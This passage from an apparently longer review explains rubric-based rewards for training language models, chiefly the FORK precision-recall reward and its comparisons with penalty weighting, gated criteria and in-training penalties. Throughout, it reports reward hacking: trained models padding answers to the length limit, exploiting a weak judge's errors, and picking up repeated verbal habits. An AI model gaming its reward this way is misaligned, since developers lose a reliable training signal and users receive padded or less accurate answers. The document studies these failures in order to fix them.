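Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts, but only on answers from GPT-4 models, so no human rated the trained model's answers. They ran training only once per setting, and the study doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

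### FORK and the cost of each extra sentence

A grader can check every sentence a model writes instead of looking only for listed errors. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FORK, a method that builds this check into the reward. FORK combines the usual rubric score, here called recall, with precision, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct.

1. A grader model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings and headings.
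2. For each criterion the answer meets, the grader marks the units that contribute to it. The criterion has one credit, which these units share equally. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third.
3. The grader adds up each unit's credits and chooses a threshold for the answer. Units below it count as unnecessary. The grader's instructions also tell it to strike out later units that only repeat earlier ones.
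4. Separately, the grader checks whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the number of units that pass both checks, divided by the number of all units.

The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so perfect recall can't make up for very low precision.

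Suppose answer C in the loan question has ten sentences. Five state one point each: the conclusion, the sum due, the cash held, the breached condition and the main uncertainty. One repeats the conclusion, one makes the false claim about the credit line, and three are general remarks about lending. The sentences on the sum and the cash share one criterion and get half a credit each. The conclusion and its repetition share another and also get half a credit each. With a threshold of 0.5, all four sentences pass, and the grader then strikes out the repetition.

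Five of the ten sentences are therefore necessary and correct, so *P* is 0.5. C meets all the positive criteria, so *R* is 1. With β = 1, the reward is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

| Version of answer C | Sentences | Rubric score | Precision | FORK reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Without the false claim | 9 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Without one general remark | 9 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
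| Only the five useful sentences | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With ten more general remarks | 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

All five versions get the same rubric score on positive points, while FORK favours the short version. But removing the false claim raises FORK's reward no more than removing a harmless remark does. The −4 penalty, by contrast, deducts a third of the points for the false claim alone. FORK can catch errors that the rubric doesn't list, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from trivial ones.

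The FORK reward also discourages useful additions. Suppose answer A has three sentences, all necessary and correct, with a recall of 0.67 and a FORK reward of 0.80. Adding the false sentence about the warehouse lowers the reward to 0.71, whereas the original rubric missed the error. Adding the true and useful sentence about selling a subsidiary also lowers the reward to 0.71, because no criterion covers it.

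### How FORK compared with heavier weights

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and had GPT-5.4 compare the resulting answers with the untrained model's. The first four columns of figures come from RubricHub's medical test set. Length is in characters.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred over untrained model | Average length | Preferred on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
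| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 | |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Heavier weights on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

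FORK's answers won 68.0% of the comparisons on the medical test. The best earlier rubric reward, OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria during training by comparing answers, won 10.6%. FORK's answers were also well under half as long as those produced with the standard reward, but their recall was about three points lower.

The standard reward may have pushed answers to the training limit of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 characters of English. One published example repeats its advice several times before breaking off mid-sentence.

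Giving more weight to absence criteria, the remedy closest to a larger penalty, hardly worked. The preference rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test but fell slightly on HealthBench, and the answers stayed just as long. The instructions were to set the weights high enough that an answer would lose at least as much by breaking an absence criterion as it could gain by meeting more of the other criteria.

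The extra weight could apply only to errors the rubric already mentioned. The experiment also isn't a clean test of fixed penalties, because the training judge chose the weights separately for each answer. Penalties that experts wrote and weighted in advance might work better.

The row with two added criteria suggests another reason. These criteria require every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They led to a preference rate of 4.3% when used as yes-or-no verdicts on the whole answer. When Ryu and colleagues had the grader apply much the same two tests to each sentence and used the result as precision, the rate was 44.0%. A long answer fails a whole-answer test whether it has one flaw or twenty, so the model gains nothing by removing nineteen of the twenty, whereas a sentence-by-sentence score rises with each flaw removed.

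### Critical criteria in training

Points earned elsewhere can offset a deduction more easily than a failed critical criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else the answer contains.

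With this reward, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum, and coverage also improved slightly. The score was still below the untrained model's 54.1, which may be partly because strength in one group can still make up for failure in another.

*LongTraceRL* (2026) uses a simpler gate for long-document questions with a definite answer. A response earns rubric points only if its final answer is correct. Removing this condition lowered the average test score from 59.0 to 57.1, because the model could then earn points for naming relevant items even when its final answer was wrong.

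### Penalties written during training

Penalties can work when they describe what the model is actually doing. Baldo and colleagues tested this with a preference model instead of a rubric. A preference model learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Every five training steps, a strong model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits in the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty each time, and a judge then deducts 0.5 from the reward of any answer that shows the habit. Baldo and colleagues drop a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it.

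When a model was trained for clinical counselling without penalties, the share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share rose in the same way at first, but stopped rising once a penalty was added for it. In creative writing without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Training with penalties also led to higher final scores than training without them, at 3.80 instead of 3.37 on an outside counselling benchmark and 60.5 instead of 54.8 on a writing benchmark.

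These habits are easy to penalize because they recur across many answers and a judge can recognize them without special knowledge. A wrong dose is harder to penalize because it may occur in only one answer and the judge has to know the right dose. Watching the model also doesn't guarantee that rubrics will succeed, as the 10.6% for OnlineRubrics shows. The preference model may have helped by already rating the answer as a whole, so the penalties only had to correct for what it missed.

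### How far the results depend on the model and the judge

Ryu and colleagues trained only one small model, from 2024. A stronger model might pad its answers less, or might find subtler ways to raise its score. Mahmoud and colleagues tested versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and these exploited a weak judge's errors about as much as the version with 7 billion. But they didn't test whether the judges' overall ratings of the larger models' answers also fell.

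FORK's answers were preferred, but their advantage was in completeness and safety, not accuracy. On the seven-point scale, they scored 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model.

FORK needs a capable grader during training. Ryu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after comparing five candidates with the majority judgments of three frontier models on 40 answers. Its grades correlated with those judgments at 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity. A grader that doesn't recognize a rare but true fact would lower an answer's precision score, so the model being trained might learn to leave such facts out.

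A developer can check whether a model is exploiting its judge by having a second judge regrade the model's answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the reward kept rising almost until the end of training, long after the stronger judges' scores had peaked.

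The preference rates also depend heavily on the final judge's instructions. For the main results, GPT-5.4 had instructions to count false claims and mark down padding, which suits FORK. When Ryu and colleagues tried a different prompt, FORK's rate on the medical test rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but the rate for a variant with precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They did not report results under the second prompt for the standard reward or for heavier absence weights, so part of the large gap between those rewards and FORK may come from the choice of prompt.
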